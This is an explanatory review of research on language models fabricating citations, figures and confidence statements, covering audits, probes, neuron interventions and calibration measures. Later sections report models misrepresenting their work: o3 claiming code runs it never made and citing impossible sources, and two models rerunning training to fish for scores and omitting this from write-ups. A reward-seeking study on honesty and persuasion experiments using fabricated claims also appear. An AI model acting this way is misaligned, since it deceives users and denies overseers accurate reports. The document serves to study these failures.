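*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) tested models as recent as Claude Opus 4.8 without web search. Fabrication rates ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%. Across the five models released in 2026, 35.3% of responses were fabricated and only 31.8% were correct in every bibliographic detail. Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, but it answered only about half the time, so roughly a fifth of the references it supplied were invented. Only two of the 26 models ever declined to give a reference.

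### The effect of the request

Language models may invent some references because they are following instructions. Xu and colleagues, for example, used a prompt that required exactly the requested number of references and did not allow empty lists or apologies.

Naser tried to find out whether models also invent references when nobody asks for any. None of 3,030 answers contained a citation, and Naser concludes that asking for references causes models to fabricate them. But the prompts for these answers included an instruction not to cite papers, so the result shows only that the models followed it.

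In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) varied how strictly prompts required citations. Four chatbots wrote a total of 36 academic-style documents. Stricter requirements were associated with more invalid references, and unconstrained prompts with more unsupported claims in the text. The sample is small, but the pattern suggests that dropping the requirement may remove false citations without removing the unsupported claims they were attached to.

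Telling a model to be careful did not prevent errors either. Naser asked the model for papers it was "confident exist", but also asked for at least eight. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025), the prompt let GPT-4.1 leave any uncertain field blank, but 68 of its 100 references described a real paper with some details wrong, and another 17 described no known paper.

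### What separates real references from invented ones

Models are best at recalling works that their training text mentions often. Niimi tested this by asking GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checking the results by hand. Niimi used citation counts as a rough measure of how often the training text mentions a paper. For papers that existed, the similarity between the model's reference and the true record rose with the logarithm of the citation count, with a correlation of 0.75.

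A curve fitted to these data is steepest at about 90 citations. Niimi also identifies a second threshold, at 1,248 citations, above which the model tends to reproduce records almost word for word. This is the lowest count in a cluster of near-perfect records, and records above it can still contain errors. GPT-4.1 gave the wrong journal and year for a paper with 12,218 citations. Neither threshold marks the point where the model starts to invent papers, because a paper that doesn't exist has no citation count.

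Titles and first authors became more accurate even at fairly low citation counts, while co-authors and journals improved only from about 1,000 citations. Niimi attributes this to people often mentioning a title and first author in running text but giving the other details only in reference lists. The year's accuracy was unrelated to the citation count, which suggests to Niimi that the model guesses the year from the topic. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for recent papers and used 2023 as the year in its sample format. All four records that Niimi presents as typical errors are dated 2023.

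One of these records lists the right authors for a well-known paper on generative adversarial networks, a type of image-generating model, but adds "A Review and New Perspectives" to the title. The same lead author had published two highly cited papers with nearly identical titles, and several surveys used similar wording. The model seems to have merged them. Evidently, a model can get a frequently mentioned reference wrong when other frequently mentioned references resemble it.

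Recent works are harder for a model to recall, partly because fewer texts mention them and because its training text ends at some date. In Xu and colleagues' audit, the share of invented references rose from 27.6% for those dated 2000 to 98.75% for those dated 2025.

Real references also come up again when someone repeats the request. Xu and colleagues collected all the titles that a model gave in answer to the same request and calculated

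stability = 1 − (number of different titles ÷ total number of titles)

For GPT-5, stability was 0.51 for valid references and 0.04 for invented ones. Naser found that titles a model gave in only one of three runs matched a real work 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for titles it gave in at least two. Titles given by only one of the ten models matched 16.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% for titles given by three or more. We would expect this if a model that has learned a reference concentrates probability on one string, while a model that hasn't spreads it over many plausible ones.

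Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues used this difference in 2023 to detect invented references. They asked a model several times who had written a paper, rather than whether it existed, and compared the answers. A model that has invented a title tends to invent different authors each time. Szeider's *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) reports that such checks cut the share of accepted references that are false by 20–30%. The models tested in 2023, GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, are long out of date, but the finding that consistency carries information has held up.

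Asking a model directly whether a reference is accurate works much less well. Xu and colleagues tested 13 models this way, giving each 100 references taken from published papers, half of them invalid. The models were right 38% of the time on average, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

### Which details go wrong

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models for 5, 10 or 15 references on each of 50 computer science topics in eight citation styles, which came to 108,000 references. They checked each reference's title, author list, year, venue (the journal or conference) and DOI separately against OpenAlex, and had GPT-5.4-mini check doubtful cases by searching the web. Two experts reviewed 200 of the resulting labels and agreed with 93%.

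This table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the models when the prompt asked for 15 references.

| Model | Whole reference | Title | Authors | Venue | Year | DOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 8.0 | 40.2 | 13.1 | 38.6 | 40.6 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 2.3 | 32.5 | 10.3 | 26.6 | 34.0 | 17.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 3.1 | 34.4 | 9.1 | 25.9 | 33.8 | 20.2 |

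Author lists were the least accurate field in every model. This may be because small errors accumulate over a list of names, as they do in whole references that fail. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* also found that a model could be good at naming real papers but bad at naming their authors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched Claude Opus 4.6 at naming real papers but gave the correct authors less than half as often.

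The high DOI score for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is odd, because an arbitrary string should be harder to recall than a title. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model has memorised an unusual number of DOIs. The checking procedure may also have contributed, since it looked up references by DOI first. A DOI that belonged to another real paper might then have counted as correct while the title and authors counted as wrong.

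Accuracy was highest for the first two references in a list, dropped sharply at the third, and changed little after that. The models apparently began with the references they could reproduce most accurately. This pattern may explain why Xu and colleagues, whose shortest lists had ten references, found no consistent effect of list length.

Citation style made no significant difference to any field. However, Chen and colleagues had the models fill in the same five labelled fields whatever the style, so the style instruction may have changed little in what the models wrote. The comparison may therefore be a poor test of whether a model that has learned the form of references does worse in an unfamiliar style, as one might expect.

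The last two rows of the table compare a base model with its post-trained version, and the differences are small. With lists of five, the base model was slightly better on authors, titles, years and venues, and the post-trained model was better on DOIs. In this pair, at least, post-training did not create the errors. The comparison covers only references the models had to produce, not how readily each would respond that it had none. Models trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, did worse. The version built on Qwen2.5-32B got 3.0% of references entirely right, compared with 8.0% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

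### Probes for fabrication

Chen and colleagues then asked whether a model's internal activations differ when a detail is wrong. For most of this work they used only Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They put a tag around each field in the model's references, fed the references back in, and recorded the activations at every token of each field. They then trained a separate probe for each field to distinguish correct details from wrong ones. No topic appeared in both the training and test data, so the probes couldn't succeed by memorising topics.

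They measured success by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen wrong example higher than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Probes scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on the field they were trained on. When tested on a different field, such as a title probe on author names, they scored between 0.46 and 0.59, which is close to guessing.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model represents errors in each field separately and has no general signal for fabrication. They repeated the test on Mistral-Small-24B, where probes also worked well within fields but transferred noticeably better between them, so the separation depends on the model. Poor transfer also doesn't rule out a shared signal, because a probe trained only on activations for publication years may fail on activations for names even if the model has such a signal.

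A more basic doubt is that Chen and colleagues' probes could be using clues in the text of the references, since activations contain information about the words the model is reading. Naser trained a classifier on the text of references alone, using features such as the number of authors, the year and the length of the journal's name. It separated matched from unmatched references with an AUC of 0.876. Unmatched references had fewer authors, and only 5% contained "et al.", compared with 22% of matched ones.

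The probe for years may be detecting how recent a reference is rather than whether the model recalls it. The probe worked best at layer 2 of the model's 64 successive layers, with an AUC of 0.83, and became gradually worse in later layers. At layer 2 the model has done little more than identify the token. Since recent references are much more often false, a probe could do fairly well from the year alone. The author probe looks more like a sign of recall. Its AUC fell to 0.892 at layer 8 and rose to 0.935 at layer 46, deep enough for the model to have compared the names with what it has learned.

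The probes read activations from text the model had already written, so they don't show that the model had the same information before it chose the words.

### Changing the neurons

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To find out whether particular parts of the network cause false references, Chen and colleagues looked at individual neurons, as *H-Neurons* (Gao and colleagues, 2025) had done for wrong answers to factual questions. They measured how much each neuron contributes to the output of its layer:

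contribution = |*a*| × ‖*w*‖ ÷ ‖*y*‖

Here *a* is the neuron's activation, *w* is the set of weights that carries it into the layer's output *y*, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector.

The model has 1,769,472 of these neurons. The researchers trained a classifier to predict errors from their contributions, with a penalty that pushed most of its weights to zero. They repeated this on 20 random halves of the data. They kept the neurons that the classifier selected in more than 60% of these runs and that were more active when the field was wrong. This left 224 neurons for titles, 78 for authors, 129 for years, 51 for venues and 30 for DOIs. When they shuffled the labels, no neuron met these criteria.

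They then multiplied the activations of these neurons by four, or set them to zero, while the model wrote new references. For comparison, they also set the activations of the same number of randomly chosen neurons to zero. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the field the neurons belonged to.

| Field | No change | Amplified four times | Switched off | Random neurons switched off |
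|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3 | 4.7 | 82.8 | 59.9 |
| Authors | 17.5 | 8.5 | 23.7 | 15.3 |
| Year | 48.5 | 27.7 | 46.5 | 40.8 |
| Venue | 41.2 | 31.6 | 35.1 | 35.2 |
| DOI | 54.6 | 38.1 | 55.2 | 49.1 |

Amplifying the neurons made every field worse (p = 0.031). Chen and colleagues regard this as their clearest evidence of a causal link. But they did not amplify random neurons for comparison, so general damage to the model could explain some of the effect. Amplifying the title neurons reduced correct author lists to zero and correct DOIs to 2.4%, so the damage seems to have extended beyond titles.

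Switching the neurons off is the more interesting test, because it could reduce fabrication. Titles and authors improved by about six percentage points and DOIs by less than one, while years and venues got worse. Compared with switching off random neurons, the results were better in four fields and practically the same for venues. The p-value for this comparison was 0.062, but the researchers treated venues as a tie, and 0.062 is the lowest value the test can give with the four remaining pairs. The test therefore could not have reached the usual significance cut-off of 0.05, however large the effect was.

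The sample is also small. Each condition had about 100 references (ten topics, two styles and five references per prompt), so the gain in title accuracy is six or seven references. Switching off random neurons lowered title accuracy by 16 points, a surprisingly large effect for so few neurons, and that drop accounts for much of the selected neurons' advantage over random ones. The experiment makes it plausible that the selected neurons contribute to errors in one model, but it doesn't establish a reliable way to reduce those errors.

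### Recognising a name

Another interpretability study, *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), examined Google's Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many separate features. It found some features that respond to the names of athletes, films, cities and songs the model can recall facts about, and others that respond to names it can't. Activating the features for unknown names made the model refuse questions about famous people, while activating those for known names made it invent facts about people it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

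The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base model, but their features also controlled refusals in the post-trained version. This suggests that pretraining produces a familiarity signal and post-training connects it to whether the model answers.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which features for declining to answer are active by default and features for familiar names suppress them. When the researchers asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. They think his name was familiar enough to stop the model from declining, even though it couldn't recall one of his papers.

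Something similar may happen when a user asks for references on a subject. Bridge design will be familiar to a model trained on thousands of pages about it, whether or not the model can recall five papers on the subject. Neither study tested such requests, and an example about one author isn't enough to tell how often this mechanism leads to false references.

These findings only partly support the claim that a model's markers are insensitive to grounding. An invented reference usually has the same confident wording as a real one. But repeated answers vary more when the model has no reference to recall, and its activations probably carry some information about this too. The reference itself shows none of this, because the bibliographies the model learned from don't include notes that the author has forgotten a title.

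There is weaker evidence that the model could use such a signal if training rewarded it. A probe learns from labelled examples, and comparing repeated answers requires more than one answer. Opus 4.8's refusals suggest that post-training can connect some internal signal to the decision to decline, but Opus 4.8 still invented about a fifth of the references it gave.

### Invented references in published papers

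Some of these references end up in papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They searched for the titles in several databases and then in Google Scholar. Because some real references will always fail such a search, they counted only failures above the rate from before chatbots became common.

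By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. If the trends continued to the end of the year, these collections gained about 147,000 nonexistent references in 2025. Most affected papers had only a few. In biomedicine, 85% of the unmatched references that the researchers traced from preprints were still in the journal version.

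Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, audited almost 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) adds that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

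The two audits' estimates differ widely. Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central implies nearly 1,400 nonexistent references per 10,000 papers in August 2025, while Topaz and colleagues found about 51 in the last quarter of that year. The main reason is probably that Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PubMed identifier, which a nonexistent work will often lack. They also confirmed references individually, with a precision of 91%, but did not estimate how many they missed. Zhao and colleagues estimate a total without identifying which references are false, so anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would raise their figure.

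Papers contained invalid references before chatbots existed. Xu and colleagues examined 56,381 papers from eight computer science conferences and had people check every suspicious citation. From 2020 to 2024, an average of 0.89% of papers had at least one invalid citation, and in 2025, 1.61% did. One wrong title appeared in 16 papers, and the researchers traced it to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website for conference submissions. It spread because people copied it, much like the phantom article that Harzing and Kroonenberg followed.

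There is good circumstantial evidence that language models caused much of the recent rise. Zhao and colleagues found more nonexistent references in fields and individual papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing. The real researchers they could link to names in these references had 69% more publications than those named in comparable real references. This is consistent with a model recalling prominent names more easily than obscure ones. But the audits can't prove what caused any particular nonexistent reference. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that Topaz and colleagues also mention changes in journal indexing, and paper mills that sell fraudulent manuscripts, as possible causes.

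The audits also don't measure how often models invent references, because authors will have removed many of them before publication. We can't tell from the audits whether a model wrote a false reference from memory or after searching. The steepest increase began in mid-2024, about 18 months after the release of ChatGPT, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that tools that search the web and write citations automatically may explain the delay. Models that can search can still get details wrong. In Szeider's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had web access but changed the author "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" to "Manal Abu Hammad".

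Zhao and colleagues warn that future models will learn today's invented references from their training text. So far there is little sign of this. In the test of 26 models on biomedical references, the models rarely repeated fabrications already in the literature and generally produced new ones.

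## Figures and measurements reported without a source

Software can look up a reference in a catalogue, but no catalogue covers everything people have measured. To show that a model invented a percentage, a checker has to find the real data or establish that nobody collected any. Researchers have therefore studied invented statistics much less than invented references, and many of the relevant studies are about arithmetic, lists or factual claims in general.

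### How a number gets filled in

A language model given the invented opening "In a survey of British dentists, the share who reported back pain was" will almost certainly continue with a percentage, whether or not it has seen such a survey. If it has learned that surveys of back pain usually give figures between 40% and 70%, it can spread its probability over those 31 whole-number percentages instead of all 100. This lowers its loss from 4.6 nats to 3.4, although the model still has no information about back pain in dentists. It might then write "54%", which looks as exact as a measured figure.

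Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic have observed something like this division inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread), they report that many of the features active in addition problems only make it more likely that some number comes next. Other circuits determine which number, with one computing the last digit and another the approximate size.

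When the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which is hard to calculate without tools, it gave a value, but the researchers found no sign of a real calculation. They suggest it may have favoured certain digits because the cosine of a random number is most often close to 1 or −1. They can't rule out a hidden calculation, because their method misses some of what happens in the model. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that the model's written reasoning described using a calculator.

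In another version of the problem, the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model couldn't calculate the cosine it needed. Its next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so it worked backwards from 4 and gave the cosine as 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model changed its reasoning to reach the new one. But when the problem needed the square root of 64, which the model could calculate, it gave 8 whatever the user suggested.

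### Digit habits

In many real datasets, numbers begin with small digits more often than large ones. According to Benford's law, a number begins with the digit *d* with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), which is 30.1% for 1 and 4.6% for 9. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, asked whether language models learn this pattern in pretraining and make mistakes because of it. They first found that digit frequencies closely followed the law in the 22.4-terabyte text collection used to train the open model OLMo 2.

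Shao and colleagues then gave six open models seven kinds of arithmetic problem, chosen so that each digit from 0 to 9 made up 10% of the digits in the correct answers. The models wrote too many small digits. In Mistral-7B's answers, 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits, while 8 and 9 were much too rare. The skew was stronger in wrong answers, where the first incorrect digits closely followed Benford's law.

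This suggests that the models default to common digits when they are uncertain. But the benchmark balances only the digits of correct answers. The results of multiplication and division tend to begin with small digits, so a model that multiplied the wrong numbers would often produce an answer that begins with a small digit, even without a bias toward small digits.

Shao and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts a model's activations at each layer into the tokens it would predict, to find where the preference for small digits arises. Small digits gained most of their advantage in the last few layers. In those layers, the preference followed the output of the feed-forward neurons much more closely than that of attention, the part of the network that brings in information from earlier tokens. The researchers also scored how strongly each neuron favoured each digit. The total scores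 for the ten digits had a correlation of 0.949 with the digits' frequencies in the OLMo 2 training text. However, this correlation is based on only ten points, and the models in the neuron analysis (Llama 2, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Mistral) were not trained on that text.

Finally, they switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured the digit 1, but only while the model was writing digits. Across four models and four tasks, the share of 1s fell in all 16 combinations. The largest drop was from 21.6% to 10.7%, for Mistral-7B on finding roots to the nearest integer. Accuracy changed by at most 1.4 percentage points, rising in 11 combinations and falling in four. On the root-finding task, the intervention corrected 5.0% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers, but the model's accuracy fell by 0.8 points, so about 5.8% must have gone from right to wrong.

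The neurons clearly affect which digits the models write, but they account for few of the errors. Shao and colleagues also don't claim that the skew in the training text causes the skew in the output. They say that showing this would require controlled changes to the training. All their problems had answers that the model could work out from the prompt, so the tests don't show which digits a model writes when it invents a survey result.

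*TAB-AUDIT* (2026) compared tables of results written by people with tables fabricated by language models. The fabricated tables repeated the same values more often, their columns rose or fell more steadily, and their numbers had fewer decimal places. The models had evidently learned the layout and typical trends of a results table better than the irregularities that come from measuring real things. The comparison doesn't measure how often models invent results when nobody wants them to.

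### How often models invent figures

*HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025), an early benchmark, tested a closely related question on 14 models that are now long out of date, including GPT-4 and Llama 3. Some of its prompts asked for more items than exist, such as two continents with the letter "v" in their names, and told the models to write "no response" if they couldn't answer. GPT-4 gave a list 39% of the time, and on average 65% of the items in its lists did not meet the condition. The other models gave lists between 33% and 99% of the time. Larger models were not reliably better. The Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights gave lists 50%, 95% and 80% of the time.

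Another group of prompts asked how many things met a condition, such as planets beginning with "m", and required models to give the number before the list that would have supported it. GPT-4 did best, with an error score of 63%. These tests show that models often gave false answers even when they were allowed to leave the answer blank, but the answers were mostly lists of names rather than figures.

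*Provenance Before Prose* (2026) measured how often models invent numbers in running text. Models wrote reports of randomised controlled trials, and software flagged reports with numbers that didn't match the evidence. It flagged 213 of the reports that models wrote freely. A manual check found harmful fabrications in 47 of these, or 5.9% of all the freely written reports. As with references, counting every mismatch as an invention would have exaggerated the problem, here more than fourfold. The models had the trial evidence in their input, so the rate is probably higher for statistics written from memory.

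There is much less evidence about statistics than about citations. Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references, but no audit of invented statistics has come close to that scale, and there is no reliable estimate of how many invented figures reach published work.

### Information and persuasion

Invented figures matter partly because people seem to respond to the amount of information they receive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Each person rated their agreement with a political position before and after a conversation in which the model tried to persuade them to adopt it. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final opinion between these people and a control group that had no such conversation.

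In each conversation, the researchers assigned the model one of eight prompts at random. A basic prompt asked it only to be as persuasive as possible, and the others gave it a strategy, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. The most effective prompt, which told the model to present facts and evidence, shifted opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt.

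The researchers then used GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers to count the checkable claims in each conversation. Strategies that led to more claims were generally more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The average correlation was 0.76, but its 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99, so the strength of the relationship is very uncertain. The experiments also varied the prompts and training rather than the number of claims directly, so the extra claims may not have caused the gain.

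A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), limited how much the AI could write, and its advantage over expert human persuaders disappeared. The number of claims also helped explain why some human persuaders did better than others.

Accuracy fell in the conditions with the most information. Across all conditions, a model with web search rated 81% of the 466,769 claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of human fact-checkers. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims was 78% with other prompts and 62% with the information prompt. That prompt also raised the number of claims per conversation from fewer than 10 to more than 25. These figures imply that false claims rose from about two per conversation to nine or ten.

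The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information, its accuracy fell slightly further, but it became no more persuasive. After they controlled for the total number of claims, the number of inaccurate ones made no detectable difference to persuasiveness. They conclude that the inaccuracy is probably a byproduct of packing in more claims.

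That is only partly reassuring, because it also means that false claims worked about as well as true ones. If developers reward a model for changing people's minds, the reward gives it little reason to check its facts. The researchers tried a mild version of this, generating at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sending the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. For the open models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. "Checkable claims" include names and events as well as statistics, so the study doesn't show how much of the effect comes from numbers. (Numbers can certainly impress other models, which *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found to trust precise statistics even when they were impossible.)

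### Checks that never took place

A statement like "I ran the code and got 0.83" also presents evidence, and it is grounded only if the code was run. In April 2025 the research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, a report on an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In the conversations it covers, the model had no tool for running code, but it repeatedly described code it had supposedly run and the results, in one case supposedly using a laptop outside the chat.

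Users of the released version had similar experiences. Zvi Mowshowitz's *o3 Is a Lying Liar* describes a case in which o3 wrote that about a third of alternate candidates for Fulbright scholarships are later promoted. When the user asked for its sources, o3 listed private chats among them. This is only an anecdote, but it shows a model backing an unsupported figure with a source it could not have had.

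More recent models run real experiments and can still misreport them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a post-training method. The aim was to match the gains from SDPO, a recent human invention that neither model had seen. When the results were adjusted for extra training time and reruns were left out, Sol achieved 15% of those gains, and Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

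Fable 5 and Sol both reran nearly identical training several times, which gives random variation more chances to produce a good score. Transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some measures. Sol's write-up didn't mention them. The reported scores came from real runs, but readers could not tell how the models had selected them.

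Both write-ups also omitted citations, barely acknowledging earlier methods even where the models' reasoning showed that they had built on them. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, based its method on part of SDPO without saying so. Its training data probably included the SDPO paper, and it had searched the project's code for the name "SDPO".

### Imitation or reward

Imitation explains the wording of false reports well. Running code, like looking at a spreadsheet, leaves no tokens in the text, so a model can learn to put a description of a test before a result without learning that the test has to happen. Imitation would also explain why a model claims to have used a laptop it doesn't have, since human programmers use laptops.

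Imitation explains Epoch AI's results less well, because the models left out relevant information that was in their own transcripts. They may have learned to do this from human researchers, who also leave out failed runs, but rewarding a model for seeming successful would encourage such omissions more directly. Owen and Bye think the reruns were probably an attempt to exploit the scoring, though they say it is unclear how much of this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

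Transluce found that OpenAI's reasoning models, which have had more reinforcement learning, falsely claimed to have run code more often than its GPT models. This fits the reward explanation, but the two groups also differ in other ways. Transluce pointed out that the reasoning models could not see their reasoning from earlier turns. If a user asked a model how it had got an answer, it had no record to consult and may have made up a plausible account.

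Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested the role of reward more directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents indicated that the grader, the system that scores a model's answers, rewarded completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other copy's documents indicated the reverse.

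If a model's honesty doesn't depend on what it expects the grader to reward, the two copies should behave alike. In one test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. In another, it had to promise not to use a tool it needed to finish the task. The copies differed little early in training and a lot late in training, so the model's honesty had come to depend much more on what it believed the grader wanted. The tests did not involve invented statistics, and their scenarios were artificial.

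Most likely, models learn the wording of invented figures and checks by imitation, while reward affects how readily they use it. A good test would be to compare how often a base model and its post-trained version invent statistics. Chen and colleagues made this kind of comparison for references, but no one has done so for statistics.

### Showing which numbers match their source

Software can check a number if the number's source is a structured dataset. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) describes a system developed at the World Bank that does this. When a user asks a question, the software retrieves records from a database, each with an identifier, a value, a unit, a country and a date. The model then writes an answer in which each number is wrapped in a tag containing its record's identifier. Before the user sees the answer, a separate program compares every tagged number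 with its record.

A number that matches gets a verified mark, and one that doesn't gets a warning. An untagged number gets no mark, even if it is correct. Only the separate program can add the mark, so the model can't create it by writing a tick or the word "verified".

The operator decides what counts as a match. The World Bank's database gives the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 as 5.69201612823412%. In Solatorio's demonstration the model wrote 5.69%, and the number received a warning because the rule required exact equality. A rule that allowed rounding to two decimal places would have accepted it. Another possible rule accepts a displayed value *v* if it is close enough to the source value *v*\*:

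|*v* − *v*\*| ≤ max(δ, ρ × |*v*\*|)

Here δ is a fixed margin and ρ a proportional one. This rule applies only if the model also writes a qualifier such as "about", so an approximate number needs a hedge.

The mark guarantees only that a number matches a record. The record could be wrong, and the program doesn't check the sentence around the number. A model could tag the growth figure correctly but describe it as inflation, and the number would still pass. The system also can't yet verify a ratio or total that the model calculates from several records. The system's usefulness depends on the model tagging its numbers, and Solatorio gives no measurements of how reliably models do this.

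*Provenance Before Prose* tested a stricter approach, in which software first determines which claims the data support, and the report can state only those. Reproducibility rose from 79.5% with a partly templated method to 100% in the trial reports, and from 61.1% to 98.5% in reports on brain imaging. Both systems need the data in advance, so they can't confirm a statistic that a model produces from memory.

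## Hedges and statements of confidence

A hedge is grounded in a degree of confidence, and researchers have to decide how to measure that confidence. They can check a growth figure against a database, but no database records how sure a language model ought to be of a sentence. As a substitute, most measure either how much a model's answers vary when it answers the same question repeatedly or how often its answers are right.

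### Words, spread and accuracy

Suppose a model is asked ten times what year a bridge opened. It writes "certainly 1843" six times, "certainly 1848" three times and "certainly 1851" once. Its words express near-certainty, but the spread of its answers suggests about 60% confidence in 1843. We can't tell from either how often the model is right. Across many questions with this kind of split, its most common answer might be correct only 40% of the time. Even when the model gives the same answer every time, it may be repeating a popular misconception.

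Calibration usually means that a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the statements it makes with 70% confidence are true. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) uses "faithful calibration" to mean that a model's stated confidence matches the consistency of its repeated answers. A model that confidently repeats the same misconception is therefore faithfully calibrated, even though its answer is wrong.

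A common measure of ordinary calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into groups by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (*n* ÷ *N*) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The sum runs over the groups, *n* is the number of answers in a group and *N* is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 42 (70%) right. It gives another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 22 (55%) right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14, where a perfect score is zero.

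The model in this example could get a perfect score by attaching 64% to every answer, because 64 of its 100 answers are right. But its confidence would then be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports the AUC, which here measures how reliably a model states more confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. A model that always wrote 64% would score 0.5, the same as guessing.

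### Confident wording and worse answers

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues tested how confident and hesitant wording in the input affects a model's output. They wrote fifty phrases and added each one to the end of individual trivia questions. The model then completed texts such as "What is the capital of France? I think it's". They mainly used the largest version of GPT-3, a base model.

Accuracy was lower after confident phrases than after hedged ones, averaging 40% and 47% respectively across four sets of questions. For capital cities the gap was 17 percentage points. Verbs that take the truth of a statement for granted, such as "know" and "realize", caused most of the drop. "We realize it's" led to the right capital 14% of the time, while many other phrases led to it every time. Mentioning a source often helped. On one set of questions, "Online says it's" gave 66% accuracy, compared with 63%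 for a plain question, even though no online search had taken place.

Numerical statements of confidence were no more reliable than verbal ones. GPT-3 answered 57% of the questions in one set correctly after the phrase "I'm 90% sure it's". Accuracy usually peaked when the phrase contained a figure between 70% and 90%, and fell when the figure was 100%.

Zhou and colleagues looked for an explanation in the Pile, a public pretraining dataset. They counted expressions of certainty and uncertainty in its text from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. The table gives occurrences per million words.

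| Phrases | In questions | In answers |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sure", "It must be" | 280 | 104 |
| "It could be", "Maybe it's" | 222 | 436 |

People asking for help write phrases like "I'm sure it's a simple error", and people who answer often soften their advice with "I think". Even "100%" rarely expresses certainty. In a sample of 100 uses, 44 were negated, as in "never be 100% accurate", and only three meant that the writer was completely sure.

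In this text, "I'm sure" is a useful clue that the writer is asking a question and doesn't know the answer. A model that learns this has learned how people really use the phrase, but not a link between certainty and good evidence. GPT-3 had no post-training, so post-training can't explain its behaviour. The study is therefore the most direct evidence so far that pretraining text affects how models treat hedges.

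The evidence is only correlational, because Zhou and colleagues didn't train a model on text in which they had changed where the phrases appeared. GPT-3 is also older than the Pile, so the counts are a proxy for its training text, and they come from a single group of websites. The models are old too. In GPT-4, the newest of the six tested, the gap had shrunk to 82% against 79%, and in the smallest model it was slightly reversed. The experiment also tested how models respond to hedges that people wrote, which may differ from how models choose their own.

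### What models write and what readers do with it

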